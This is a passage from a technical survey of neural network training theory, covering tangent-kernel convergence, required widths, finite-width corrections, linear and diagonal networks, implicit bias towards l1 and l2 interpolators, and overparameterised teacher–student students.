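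Yet in Du and colleagues' experiments, wider networks converged faster. They trained on 1,000 random points from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random targets. They attribute the faster convergence to a wider network having a more stable kernel and therefore a larger smallest eigenvalue.

The averaging argument for random features supports this explanation, because it shows that the expected smallest eigenvalue of K₀ cannot fall as m grows. It also shows that this expectation cannot exceed λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel. Width can thus recover speed that a narrow network loses to the randomness of its initial kernel, but it cannot raise the rate beyond that of the limit kernel. For networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2023) show in *Wide Neural Networks* that, for any ε > 0, the residual decays like exp(−(λ₀ − ε)t)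 at sufficient width. The provable rate for |r(t)| therefore only doubles, from λ₀/2 in Du and colleagues' guarantee to λ₀ at infinite width.

A narrow network can also beat the ceiling if its kernel grows during training, as Jacot and colleagues suspected of theirs.

### How wide is wide enough

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. In fixed dimension, λ₀ usually shrinks as more inputs are added and lie closer together, so the required width grows even faster than n⁶. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width.

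*Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) covers shallow networks with differentiable activations, and its result for ReLU requires slightly more neurons. According to the review of earlier work in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), the 2019 paper's condition is that the square root of the number of parameters exceeds n, so the total number of parameters, rather than neurons, has to be of order n².

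Another improvement came from tracking a simpler quantity than the whole tangent kernel. The kernel is a sum of one term per layer, and no term has a negative eigenvalue. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least that of the output weights' term, which depends only on the responses of the last hidden layer. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) bounds how much these responses change. A ReLU response never changes by more than its input does, even when the neuron switches on or off, so the proof doesn't need to count switches.

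Nguyen's network has no 1/√m factor scaling its output, so the guaranteed rate at which training error decays per unit of time grows with the width m, but the guaranteed progress per step does not.

With specially chosen starting weights, Nguyen needs only n neurons in the last hidden layer. The output weights start at zero, and the hidden weights start as a suitable set of values multiplied by a large constant. If the constant is large enough, the responses are so strong that tiny relative changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. The large starting weights, rather than extra width, keep the network close to its start. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) had already obtained width n for other activations, but its method does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

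Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, use a much smaller width, of order log n, for high-dimensional inputs that are only weakly correlated. For exactly perpendicular inputs, they find that the decay rate rises during training from order 1/n to order 1/√n. A constant kernel cannot produce this rise, because the fast components of the residual vanish first and the overall rate can then only fall. At this small width, the network's kernel changes substantially as the network fits the data.

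| Result | Network | Sufficient width, up to constants | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work, as reported by Nguyen | Deep ReLU, every hidden layer | n⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Du and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU, last hidden layer only | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Nguyen | One hidden ReLU layer, standard start | n² | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU, specially chosen start | n | 10³ |
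| Dana and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer, weakly correlated inputs | log n | 7 |

The last column omits constants and powers of λ₀, so it shows how the required width grows with n rather than giving usable widths. The assumptions also differ from row to row. For example, Nguyen's n³ requires narrow earlier layers and low-dimensional inputs, because the full condition also contains the cube of the earlier layers' width or the input dimension, whichever is larger.

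A network generally needs at least n parameters to fit n arbitrary targets. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, bound the smallest kernel eigenvalue from below for deep networks with about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, which can mean as few as √n neurons. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) proves exponential convergence for shallow networks with both layers trained, at a width that grows more slowly than n².

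With explicit constants, the argument requires networks far wider than those used in practice. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) formalises a version of it in the proof-checking language Lean, for the smooth activation tanh and a network whose output starts at zero. The theorem gives |r(t)|² ≤ |y|²·exp(−λ₀t/2). Depending on the inputs, it requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples, and between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32.

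Almost all of this width serves to stop the kernel from drifting during training. Making the initial kernel accurate takes only about 2 × 10⁸ neurons for 16 examples. Zhu estimates that a sharper variance bound would reduce this number by a factor of 36 to 121, but the theorem does not yet use that improvement, and it would not affect the drift condition.

All these widths are sufficient, but experiments suggest that they are far from necessary. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 images. Its outputs, and even its individual weights, closely followed the predictions of the linear approximation taken at initialisation.

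### Corrections at finite width

A finite network's initial kernel K₀ differs from K_∞, and this difference is larger than the kernel's subsequent change during training. With one hidden layer, K₀ has mean K_∞ at every width, as with random features, and fluctuates around it by an amount of order 1/√m.

In deeper networks, the mean itself differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/m. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) compute this shift in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* and find that their formulas match randomly drawn networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, they show that the mean of K₀(x, x) has no such correction, although the means of entries for two different inputs do.

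During training the kernel changes by only about 1/m. Each neuron moves by about 1/√m, which changes its contribution to the kernel by about the same amount. The kernel averages m such contributions, so it could also change by about 1/√m. But with a smooth activation and one hidden layer, the leading change in each neuron's contribution is proportional to its output weight a_j, which is positive or negative with equal probability. The changes therefore largely cancel, making their average smaller by another factor of about √m.

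In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) used a more general conjecture to show that the kernel's average change at any fixed time is of order 1/m. They proved the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for deep linear networks, but not for deep ReLU networks with different inputs. They also measured the quantity that governs the kernel's initial rate of change in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. It fell as m^−1.03 for ReLU and m^−1.01 for tanh.

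Lee and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Their theorem bounds the kernel's change by order 1/√m, but in their experiments the change was closer to 1/m. This explains why they could predict a network's training better from its own initial kernel than from K_∞. Using the network's own kernel removes the error of order 1/√m that comes from using K_∞, and leaves only the smaller error from the kernel's change during training.

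A small error in the kernel changes the exponent in the residual's decay. Suppose the limit kernel has an eigenvalue of 1 along some direction and the finite network's kernel has an eigenvalue of 0.95. At time t, the fraction of the residual's component along that direction that remains is exp(−0.95t) in the finite network, compared with exp(−t) in the limit.

| Time | Predicted share left | Actual share left | Difference | Actual divided by predicted |
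|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.019 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000075 | 0.000029 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² | 148 |

The difference between the two shares is never much above 0.019 and soon vanishes, but it grows without limit relative to the remaining residual. An error ε in an eigenvalue λ produces a difference of about εt·exp(−λt), so the relative error is about εt at first and later grows exponentially. Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula for the first correction to the outputs has the same structure, with the accumulated kernel change multiplied by the decaying exponential.

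The network takes a time of 7.27 to reduce the component to a thousandth of its initial value, 5 per cent longer than the 6.91 predicted by the limit. For the same ε, the percentage difference is larger along directions with small eigenvalues, so the end of training is the hardest part to predict from the limit kernel.

Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrank with width but grew with the number of examples. A network wide enough to match the infinite-width prediction when trained on a few hundred examples may therefore be too narrow to match it when trained on 50,000.

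### In what sense the fitted function has a limit

For a wide network under kernel scaling, the constant-kernel formula for the end of training,

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

holds approximately, and K approaches K_∞ as m grows. The starting function f₀ does not settle in the same way. Its value at each input is a sum of m independent random terms divided by √m, which keeps its typical size fixed while its distribution becomes Gaussian. In the limit f₀ is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Neal described this limit in 1996, long before the tangent kernel.

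Under the formula, the trained function has none of this randomness at the training inputs, since every network fits the targets there. Some of it remains at other inputs, so two infinitely wide networks with different random starts generally end at different functions.

In the extreme case where Du and colleagues' network has only one training input x₁, the input weights move only in the direction of x₁. The output at any input x perpendicular to x₁ therefore stays at its initial value, f₀(x). For a wide network, f₀(x) is a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.71, unrelated to the target.

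When the initial weights are random, the fitted function therefore converges in distribution. Since the formula is linear in f₀, the limit is again a Gaussian process, with mean K_∞(x, X) K_∞(X, X)⁻¹y. Lee and colleagues compared this prediction with 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the predicted values throughout training.

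They also point out that training can differ from Bayesian inference, which keeps the random starting functions that fit the data and discards the rest. In the infinite-width limit, training only the output weights gives the same distribution as this selection, but training all the weights generally does not.

Starting the network's output at zero is enough to make the limit a single fixed function. To do this, Zhu draws m/2 neurons, duplicates each, and gives the two copies output weights of +1 and −1. The copies' outputs cancel at the start but their gradients do not, so the network can still learn. As m grows, the trained function converges to the minimum-norm interpolator of K_∞. The average of many networks with independent random starts approaches the same function, because their initial outputs f₀ average to zero.

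The limit holds for the fully trained function as well as at fixed times. This requires the same exponential bound on the residual for every sufficiently large width, which Du and colleagues' theorem provides. Lee and colleagues accordingly prove that, with high probability, a wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its linear approximation at all times. Carvalho and colleagues obtain the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for the distance between the network and its infinite-width limit.

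These statements exclude a small probability of a bad initialisation. A distance between whole distributions has to include the bad initialisations, which makes a bound that is uniform in time harder to prove. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They show that, for smooth, bounded activations, the squared distance between the trained output and its Gaussian limit is at most of order (log m)/m at any fixed time.

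Their full bound has a second term that grows like t⁸ with the training time t. This term also contains a high negative power of the width m, so it stays small as long as t grows no faster than a power of m. The growth with time comes from rare initialisations at which the kernel's smallest eigenvalue has no lower bound. Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether t⁸ is the true growth rate or a by-product of the proof.

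The theory is more developed for the starting function alone. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves that the network's output at a single input is within a distance of order 1/√m of its Gaussian limit, even if the starting weights are not Gaussian. Such bounds cover only finitely many inputs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) compares them with bounds for the whole function, which restrict the set of inputs, use a different distance, or have a slower rate.

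### The fitted curve in one dimension

For one-dimensional inputs it is possible to write the limit kernel down and see which curve it selects. Let each neuron compute σ(b_j x + c_j), where c_j is a trained constant, or bias. The neuron's response is flat on one side of a bend and a straight slope on the other. Suppose that b_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the bends are spread evenly between −S and S, that the output weights start at +1 or −1, and that the network's output starts at zero. For inputs between −S and S, the limit kernel is then the sum of

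K_out(x, x′) = xx′/2 + S²/6 + |x − x′|³/(24S), from training the output weights, and

K_in(x, x′) = ½(1 + xx′)(1 − |x − x′|/(2S)), from training the input weights and biases.

The fitted function is a weighted sum of the curves K(x, x_i), one for each training input. If only the output weights are trained, each curve consists of two cubic pieces that join at x_i with matching slope and curvature. The fitted function is therefore a cubic spline whose pieces meet at the training inputs.

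For K_out, the squared norm of a function f is 2S times the integral of f″(x)², plus a term for the straight-line part of f that becomes relatively unimportant as S grows. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore close to the natural cubic spline when S is large. This spline is the curve through the data with the least total squared curvature. If the neurons' bends have an uneven density p(x), the integrand becomes f″(x)²/p(x), so curvature is penalised less where there are many neurons.

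A smoothing spline uses the same curvature penalty but does not have to pass through every point. It minimises the squared residual plus a multiple of the integral of f″(x)². Because this is a form of ridge regression, stopping gradient flow early gives a similar curve.

Training the input weights adds K_in, which has a corner at x = x′. The fitted curve then has corners at the training inputs, although it still consists of cubic pieces between them. Take S = 2 and the three points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The curves through them differ at x = 0.5:

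| Curve | Value at x = 0.5 | Shape at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural cubic spline | 0.688 | smooth |
| Infinitely wide network, output weights trained | 0.679 | smooth |
| Infinitely wide network, all weights trained | 0.622 | slope jumps from 0.47 to −0.47 |
| Straight lines between the points | 0.5 | slope jumps from 1 to −1 |

How closely the fitted curve resembles a smooth cubic spline therefore depends on how much the output weights contribute to the kernel. K_in is proportional to the average squared output weight at the start, so smaller starting output weights make the corners weaker. In the conventional software set-up, the output weights' part of the kernel outgrows K_in as m increases, and the fitted curve approaches the smooth spline. Under kernel scaling with output weights of ±1, the corners remain at any width.

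Du and colleagues also say in general terms that training either layer alone can bring the training error to zero, but that the resulting functions differ. The input weights affect the fitted function even though each barely moves, because the small changes across m neurons add up to a change of fixed size in the output.

### The objection that the network learns no features

A common criticism of this regime is that the network learns no features, meaning its hidden neurons do not adapt to the data. Each neuron's response changes by only about 1/√m, and in the limit K_∞ is fixed before training and does not depend on the targets. If the target depends on only one of 100 input coordinates, K_∞ does not learn to give that coordinate more weight. Guillen and colleagues state that feature learning is absent at infinite width, and Zhu lists the same limitation.

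The criticism describes the limit correctly. It does not affect the convergence proof or the formula for the fitted function, but it restricts what they can explain. A theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain why the students with a factor of 1/m predicted so well in Chizat and colleagues' teacher–student experiment.

It is less clear how far the criticism applies to practical networks. Lee and colleagues used squared loss to train a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They found that its training closely matched that of its linear approximation, and concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in this regime.

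The same authors also report that, in earlier comparisons, infinitely wide networks did as well as or better than finite ones for many fully connected architectures, but worse for convolutional architectures without pooling. So a close match in one wide network trained at a small step size does not show that networks in ordinary use behave the same way.

At finite width m, the kernel responds to the data through corrections of order 1/m, which are the first sign of feature learning. Under kernel scaling, a network with ten times as many neurons has a kernel that changes about a tenth as much during training, so widening the network makes it learn less about which features matter.

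## Two-layer linear networks

Under kernel scaling, a fixed factor in front of the sum determines how far the neurons move. Without such a factor, the size of the starting weights can have the same effect. This is easiest to see in two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation. They compute only linear functions, which a single layer could also compute, but training them is still a nonlinear problem because the output depends on products of weights. A two-layer linear network can represent every linear function if it has at least as many neurons as inputs or outputs, whichever number is smaller. Here, overparameterised means having more neurons than that minimum.

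### One input

Take a network with one input and one output, f(x) = wx, where

w = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_m v_m.

Neuron j has input weight u_j and output weight v_j. The only training example is x = 1 with target w*, so the residual is w* − w. Gradient flow moves each weight in proportion to its partner:

du_j/dt = (w* − w)v_j and dv_j/dt = (w* − w)u_j.

By the product rule,

dw/dt = (w* − w)s, where s = Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²).

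The number s is the tangent kernel at the training input, so it is the current decay rate of the residual. During training, s changes at the rate ds/dt = 4(w* − w)w. Both s² and 4w² therefore change at the rate 8(w* − w)ws, so s² − 4w² stays constant.

The conserved quantity s² − 4w² is the product of s + 2w = Σ(u_j + v_j)² and s − 2w = Σ(u_j − v_j)². Gradient flow multiplies every u_j + v_j by a common factor and divides every u_j − v_j by the same factor, so the product of the two sums stays constant.

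Suppose that the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance τ². The average of s² − 4w² at the start is then exactly 4(mτ²)², and in a wide network the actual value is close to this average. Since w ends at w*, the final decay rate is about

2√((mτ²)² + w*²).

This formula depends on width only through the product mτ². The table shows the case w* = 1 for networks that start at w = 0.

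| mτ² | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Time until 1 per cent of the residual is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 20.1 | 0.23 |

The first two networks have almost the same final rate but different training times, because weights near zero produce small derivatives, which slow the start of training. This delay grows only like the logarithm of 1/(mτ²). In the last network, the kernel barely changes, and training is the same as plain linear regression but 20 times as fast.

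The effect of width therefore depends on how τ changes with m. If τ is fixed, the rate grows in proportion to m when m is large. If τ² = 1/m, the final rate is 2.83 at every width. If τ² = 1/m², wider networks train more slowly. Under kernel scaling, the final rate is about 2√(1 + w*²/m). For w* = 1, it falls from 2.10 at width 10 to 2.01 at width 100. The rate is higher in narrow networks because their kernels grow more during training, as Jacot and colleagues suspected.

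### Several inputs and outputs

With several inputs and outputs, the weights form a matrix U with one row per input and a matrix V with one row per output, and the network's coefficients are the entries of UVᵀ. The conserved quantity is now the imbalance, the m-by-m matrix UᵀU − VᵀV. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a short proof that UᵀU and VᵀV change at the same rate under gradient flow, whatever the loss. In the one-input network, the imbalance has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and s² − 4w² is their squared difference.

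Min, Tarmoun and colleagues used the imbalance to prove exponential convergence in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*. Their rate also depends on the margin of the starting weights, which for one input is |w*| − |w* − w₀|, where w₀ is the starting value of w. The margin is positive if w₀ is closer to the target than zero is. In that case the product w can never return to zero, because the loss never rises. Write Δ for the gap between the eigenvalues of the imbalance, and μ for the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. The loss then satisfies

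L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2t√(Δ² + 4μ²)).

The general theorem also combines imbalance and margin, with corrections for unequal eigenvalues of the imbalance and a factor for the data. Either enough imbalance or a positive margin guarantees exponential convergence. With neither, training can fail. For example, a single neuron with u = 1 and v = −1 has no imbalance, and its margin is negative for the target w* = 1. The product uv rises from −1 towards zero and never becomes positive.

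Random starting weights almost never cause this failure. Min and colleagues take τ² = m^(−2a), with a between ¼ and ½, and show that in wide networks the relevant measure of imbalance exceeds mτ² with high probability. The guaranteed rate therefore grows like m^(1−2a), so it does not depend on width when a = ½.

Width also makes the error decay at more equal rates in different directions. In experiments under kernel scaling, Min and colleagues found that the loss of a network with 30 neurons fell quickly and then slowed, while the loss of a network with 1,000 neurons fell at a nearly steady rate. They attribute this difference to the narrow network's random initialisation having both fast and slow directions.

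Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found a close matrix counterpart of the one-input formula. A matrix stretches certain perpendicular input directions by factors called its singular values. For wide networks with random Gaussian weights, the speed of learning along a direction with current singular value σ is approximately proportional to

2√(σ² + (mτ²)²).

A direction is lazy while σ is well below mτ², and speeds up once σ exceeds mτ². One network can therefore be lazy in some directions but not others.

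Tu and colleagues apply this to a network trained on a noisy copy of a low-rank d-by-d matrix, meaning one with few nonzero singular values. If mτ² is much larger than the singular values of the true matrix, the network learns signal and noise at the same speed, and its error on the true matrix stays high throughout training. If mτ² is much smaller, learning speeds up along the strong directions, and the network fits them before the noise. Training has to stop at that point, because every entry has a target and the only matrix that fits them all includes the noise. A smaller mτ² can reduce the best error, but the network takes longer to reach it.

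### Gradient descent with finite steps

Several of these results extend to ordinary gradient descent. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves convergence for deep linear networks whose width grows nearly in proportion to their depth, and shows that enough width removes an exponential dependence on depth. For two layers, *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) covers finite widths, finite steps and losses other than squared loss. Finite steps change the imbalance, but with suitable step sizes it stays close to its starting value. If the width is at least the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely meet the condition for convergence.

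Near the end of training, with the best step size, their bound multiplies the loss at each step by

1 − ρ/κ.

Here ρ is the corresponding constant for plain regression without a hidden layer, and κ measures how unevenly the weights rescale the gradient in different directions. Since κ is at least 1, this bound can't give a better factor than that of plain regression. Xu and colleagues show that large width and large starting weights bring κ close to 1. Width therefore removes a slowdown caused by the extra layer when training is measured in steps, whereas it can appear to speed up training without limit when measured in flow time.

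Min and colleagues had seen a related problem in an experiment where they made one layer's starting weights larger and the other's smaller, leaving the starting function unchanged. At the same small step size, the networks with more imbalance converged faster. They warn that imbalance may not speed up gradient descent at its largest stable step size, since nobody knew how imbalance affects that limit.

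### Directions absent from the training data

The starting weights also affect the fitted function. Suppose the one-input network has a second input that is zero in the only training example, and let z_j be the weight from this input to neuron j. The network's coefficient for the second input is Σ_j z_j v_j. In the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, this coefficient is zero.

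Gradient flow never changes the z_j, because the second input is always zero in training. It does change the v_j, and so the coefficient. The z_j are independent of the v_j at all times, so the coefficient has a variance of τ² times the sum of the v_j². At the end of training, that sum is about half the final rate s. For w* = 1 this gives:

| Width m | mτ² | Final rate | Typical size of the unwanted coefficient |
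|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 10 | 20.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20.1 | 0.10 |

Making the network 100 times as wide at fixed mτ² leaves the decay rate of the training error unchanged and brings the learned function ten times closer to the minimum-norm interpolator. At a fixed width, larger initial weights speed up training but move the learned function further from that interpolator.

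Min and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. With τ² = m^(−2a), the distance from the minimum-norm interpolator is at most of order m^(½−2a) with high probability. For a = ½, a hundredfold increase in width reduces the bound by a factor of 10 and leaves the guaranteed rate unchanged. For a = 0.3, the same increase raises the guaranteed rate by a factor of 6.3 but reduces the bound by only about 1.6. A smaller a, meaning larger starting weights, therefore makes the guaranteed rate grow faster with width and the bound shrink more slowly.

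### Diagonal networks and the choice between two norms

In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own hidden neurons and shares none with the other inputs. The choice of starting scale then affects the fitted function even at infinite width. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this effect exactly. Let each input have m neurons, so that its coefficient is β_i = Σ_j u_ij v_ij, and let the starting coefficients be close to zero. The growing and shrinking factors from the one-input network now give

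β_i(t) = mτ² · sinh(2g_i(t)),

where sinh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2 and g_i(t) is the sum, over the training examples, of input i times that example's residual added up over time.

If training reaches zero error, the final coefficients minimise

Q(β) = Σ_i [ β_i arcsinh(β_i/(mτ²)) − √(β_i² + (mτ²)²) ]

among all coefficients that fit the data, where arcsinh is the inverse of sinh. To see why, note that the derivative of Q with respect to β_i is arcsinh(β_i/(mτ²)), which equals 2g_i. The vector of these derivatives is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it is perpendicular to every change in the coefficients that preserves the fit. Since Q is convex, no such change can lower it.

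When mτ² is large, Q is close to a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, so gradient flow converges to the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm, the ordinary length of the coefficient vector. When mτ² is very small, the sum of absolute values, or l1 norm, dominates Q, so gradient flow favours solutions with many zeros, as Chou and colleagues describe. If only k of d inputs affect the target, the smallest-l1 interpolator can predict well from about k·log d random examples, whereas the smallest-l2 interpolator needs on the order of d.

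For example, if the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2, the smallest-l2 interpolator has coefficients (0.8, 0.4) and the smallest-l1 interpolator has (1, 0).

| mτ² | Final coefficients | Time until 1 per cent of the residual is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.81 and 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 and 0.07 | 1.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 and 0.02 | 1.53 |

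*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) uses this dependence to tune the implicit regularisation of diagonal networks between the two norms.

The effect also appears in fully connected linear networks, which Woodworth and colleagues trained on 60 entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank one. The outcome changed near mτ² = 1. Well below this value, training produced a matrix with nearly the smallest possible sum of singular values, the matrix version of the l1 norm, while well above it the unobserved entries kept their initial values.

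### How small the start has to be

Reaching the smallest-l1 interpolator can require a very small start. Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small one is enough. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact dependence for given data with a unique smallest-l1 interpolator. They use networks with one unit for each sign of each coefficient and equal starting weights. Let ε be the starting weight raised to the power of the network's depth, which for two layers plays the role of mτ². As ε goes to zero, the distance from the smallest-l1 interpolator shrinks in proportion to

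ε^(1−ϱ) for two layers, and ε for three or more.

The number ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. When weight is added to coefficients that are zero in the smallest-l1 interpolator, the other coefficients may be able to shrink without changing the fit, and ϱ is the most they can shrink per unit of added weight. In the example above, adding 1 to the second coefficient allows the first to fall by ½, so ϱ = ½ and the distance shrinks like √ε. If ϱ is 0.9, reducing the distance tenfold requires an initialisation 10¹⁰ times smaller. In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy targets, ϱ was very close to 1, and deeper networks came much closer to the smallest-l1 interpolator.

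Depth increases training time, however. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training in the limit of very small starting weights. The coefficients stay near zero until one grows large enough to matter. Training then adjusts the coefficients that have grown, until another one grows too. Halving all the starting weights doubles the wait for the first coefficient to grow in a three-layer network, but adds only a fixed amount of time in a two-layer network.

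Zhao and colleagues also show that deeper networks generally minimise a weighted l1 norm, whose coefficients depend on the relative sizes of the layers' initial weights. For the standard two-layer network these coefficients are all equal, so in this limit it matters only that the initial weights are small overall.

### Speed and selection with a common cause

In the two-input example, the networks that train faster also end further from the smallest-l1 interpolator, because the starting scale affects both. Rescaling time alone would speed up training without changing the final coefficients, so a correlation between training speed and the fitted function need not mean that one causes the other.

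The correlation also depends on the architecture. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, by Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, studies fully connected networks whose output weights start at zero and whose input weights start as perpendicular vectors of equal length. These networks reach the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm at every starting scale. A larger scale gives a larger starting kernel, so training starts faster, but the final function is the same and only the hidden layer differs. In networks with a single output, a small starting scale leaves the input weights dominated by the one direction the network uses for its prediction, while a large scale leaves them with roughly equal strength in all directions.

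## Students with more neurons than the teacher

In two-layer linear networks, the size of the starting weights changes how fast the residual decays, but the decay is still exponential. Surplus neurons can change the decay law itself, which has been proved for student networks that learn to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. A student is overparameterised when its width m exceeds the teacher's width m*.

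Most of these results use the population loss, which averages the squared error over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set. If the inputs are Gaussian, a student with zero population loss computes the teacher's function everywhere. The teacher's function is then the only interpolating function, and extra neurons can affect only how fast the student approaches it.

### Quadratic neurons

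The slowdown is easiest to derive for neurons that square their input. Let the student compute

f(x) = (1/m) · [ (w₁·x)² + … + (w_m·x)² ] = x·Zx, with Z = (1/m) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ,

where w_j w_jᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of products of entries of w_j. The teacher has a matrix Z* of the same form. Students with the same Z compute the same function, whatever their width. Width limits only the rank of Z, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is at most m. Suppose that Z* has rank m*.

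For standard Gaussian inputs, a quarter of the expected squared error is

L = ½‖Z − Z*‖² + ¼(tr(Z − Z*))²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Leave out the trace term for now. Under mean-field scaling, with time sped up by a factor of m, gradient flow on the neurons gives

dZ/dt = 2Z*Z + 2ZZ* − 4Z².

The width m doesn't appear in this equation. If Z and Z* have the same eigenvectors, each eigenvalue z of Z evolves separately. Where the teacher's eigenvalue is μ,

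dz/dt = 4z(μ − z).

Along a direction that the teacher uses, μ is positive and z approaches it exponentially, with an error that shrinks like exp(−4μt). Along a direction that the teacher does not use, μ is zero and the equation becomes

dz/dt = −4z², with the solution z(t) = z(0)/(1 + 4z(0)t).

At late times z is close to 1/(4t), whatever its initial value. Each unneeded direction therefore adds about 1/(32t²) to the loss. With one such direction, the loss falls to 10⁻⁶ at t ≈ 177 and to 10⁻⁸ at t ≈ 1,770.

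The decay is slow because the loss is so flat along these directions. If b is the size of the student's weights along an unneeded direction, then z = b² and the loss is ½b⁴. Near zero, this curve is much flatter than a parabola because its slope, 2b³, vanishes faster than b. In the residual equation, the tangent kernel's eigenvalue along this part of the residual is proportional to z, so the decay rate falls to zero as the error does. This does not happen in the settings covered by the proofs of exponential decay for wide ReLU networks on finite data, where the smallest kernel eigenvalue stays above a positive constant.

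A student with m neurons generally has min(m, d) − m* unneeded directions. The late loss grows with this number, so it increases with m until m reaches the input dimension d. Widening the student further adds no more directions, even at infinite width.

Restoring the trace term changes the constant but not the power of t. The surplus eigenvalues make the trace of Z too large, and the trace term responds by shrinking every eigenvalue slightly. The eigenvalues along the teacher's directions settle a little below their targets, and the surplus ones fall faster than before. With p unneeded directions, solving the equations for large t gives a loss of about

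p(m* + 2) / (32(m* + 2 + p)t²).

For a teacher with one neuron and a student with nine unneeded directions, this is a quarter of the value without the trace term, but it still increases with p.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training of a Shallow Neural Network*, analyse the full loss without assuming that Z and Z* share eigenvectors. They prove that, for almost every random start, the student recovers Z* exactly whenever m is at least m*. Their decay rates depend on μ, now the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Z*:

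| Student and teacher | Loss at late times |
|---|---|
| m below m* | levels off above zero |
| m = m*, both below d | at most of order exp(−4μt) |
| m above m*, with m* below d | at most of order 1/t² |
| m and m* both at least d | at most of order exp(−8μt) |

When the teacher is narrower than the input dimension, the fastest student is the one with exactly m* neurons. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the rank of Z, which stays at min(m, d) throughout training and can drop only in the limit of infinite time. A student with m* neurons already has the right rank, but a wider student's surplus eigenvalues have to shrink to zero. They add that the teacher's width is usually unknown and that it is unclear how to infer it from the outputs.

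The difference between exp(−4μt) and exp(−8μt) comes from the student's starting orientation. A student with m* neurons generally starts with some weight outside the directions the teacher uses. The entries of Z that link a teacher direction to an unused one shrink only like exp(−2μt), and the loss contains their squares, which shrink like exp(−4μt). If the teacher uses all d directions, there are no such entries.

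Adding neurons lowers the final error when the student has fewer neurons than the teacher. If the teacher's eigenvalues are distinct, a student with m neurons learns the m largest and raises each by the sum of the others divided by m + 2. For example, a student with two neurons and a teacher with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 ends with eigenvalues 3.25 and 2.25. A third neuron removes the remaining error, and a fourth makes the error decay more slowly at the end of training.

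### A ReLU teacher with one neuron

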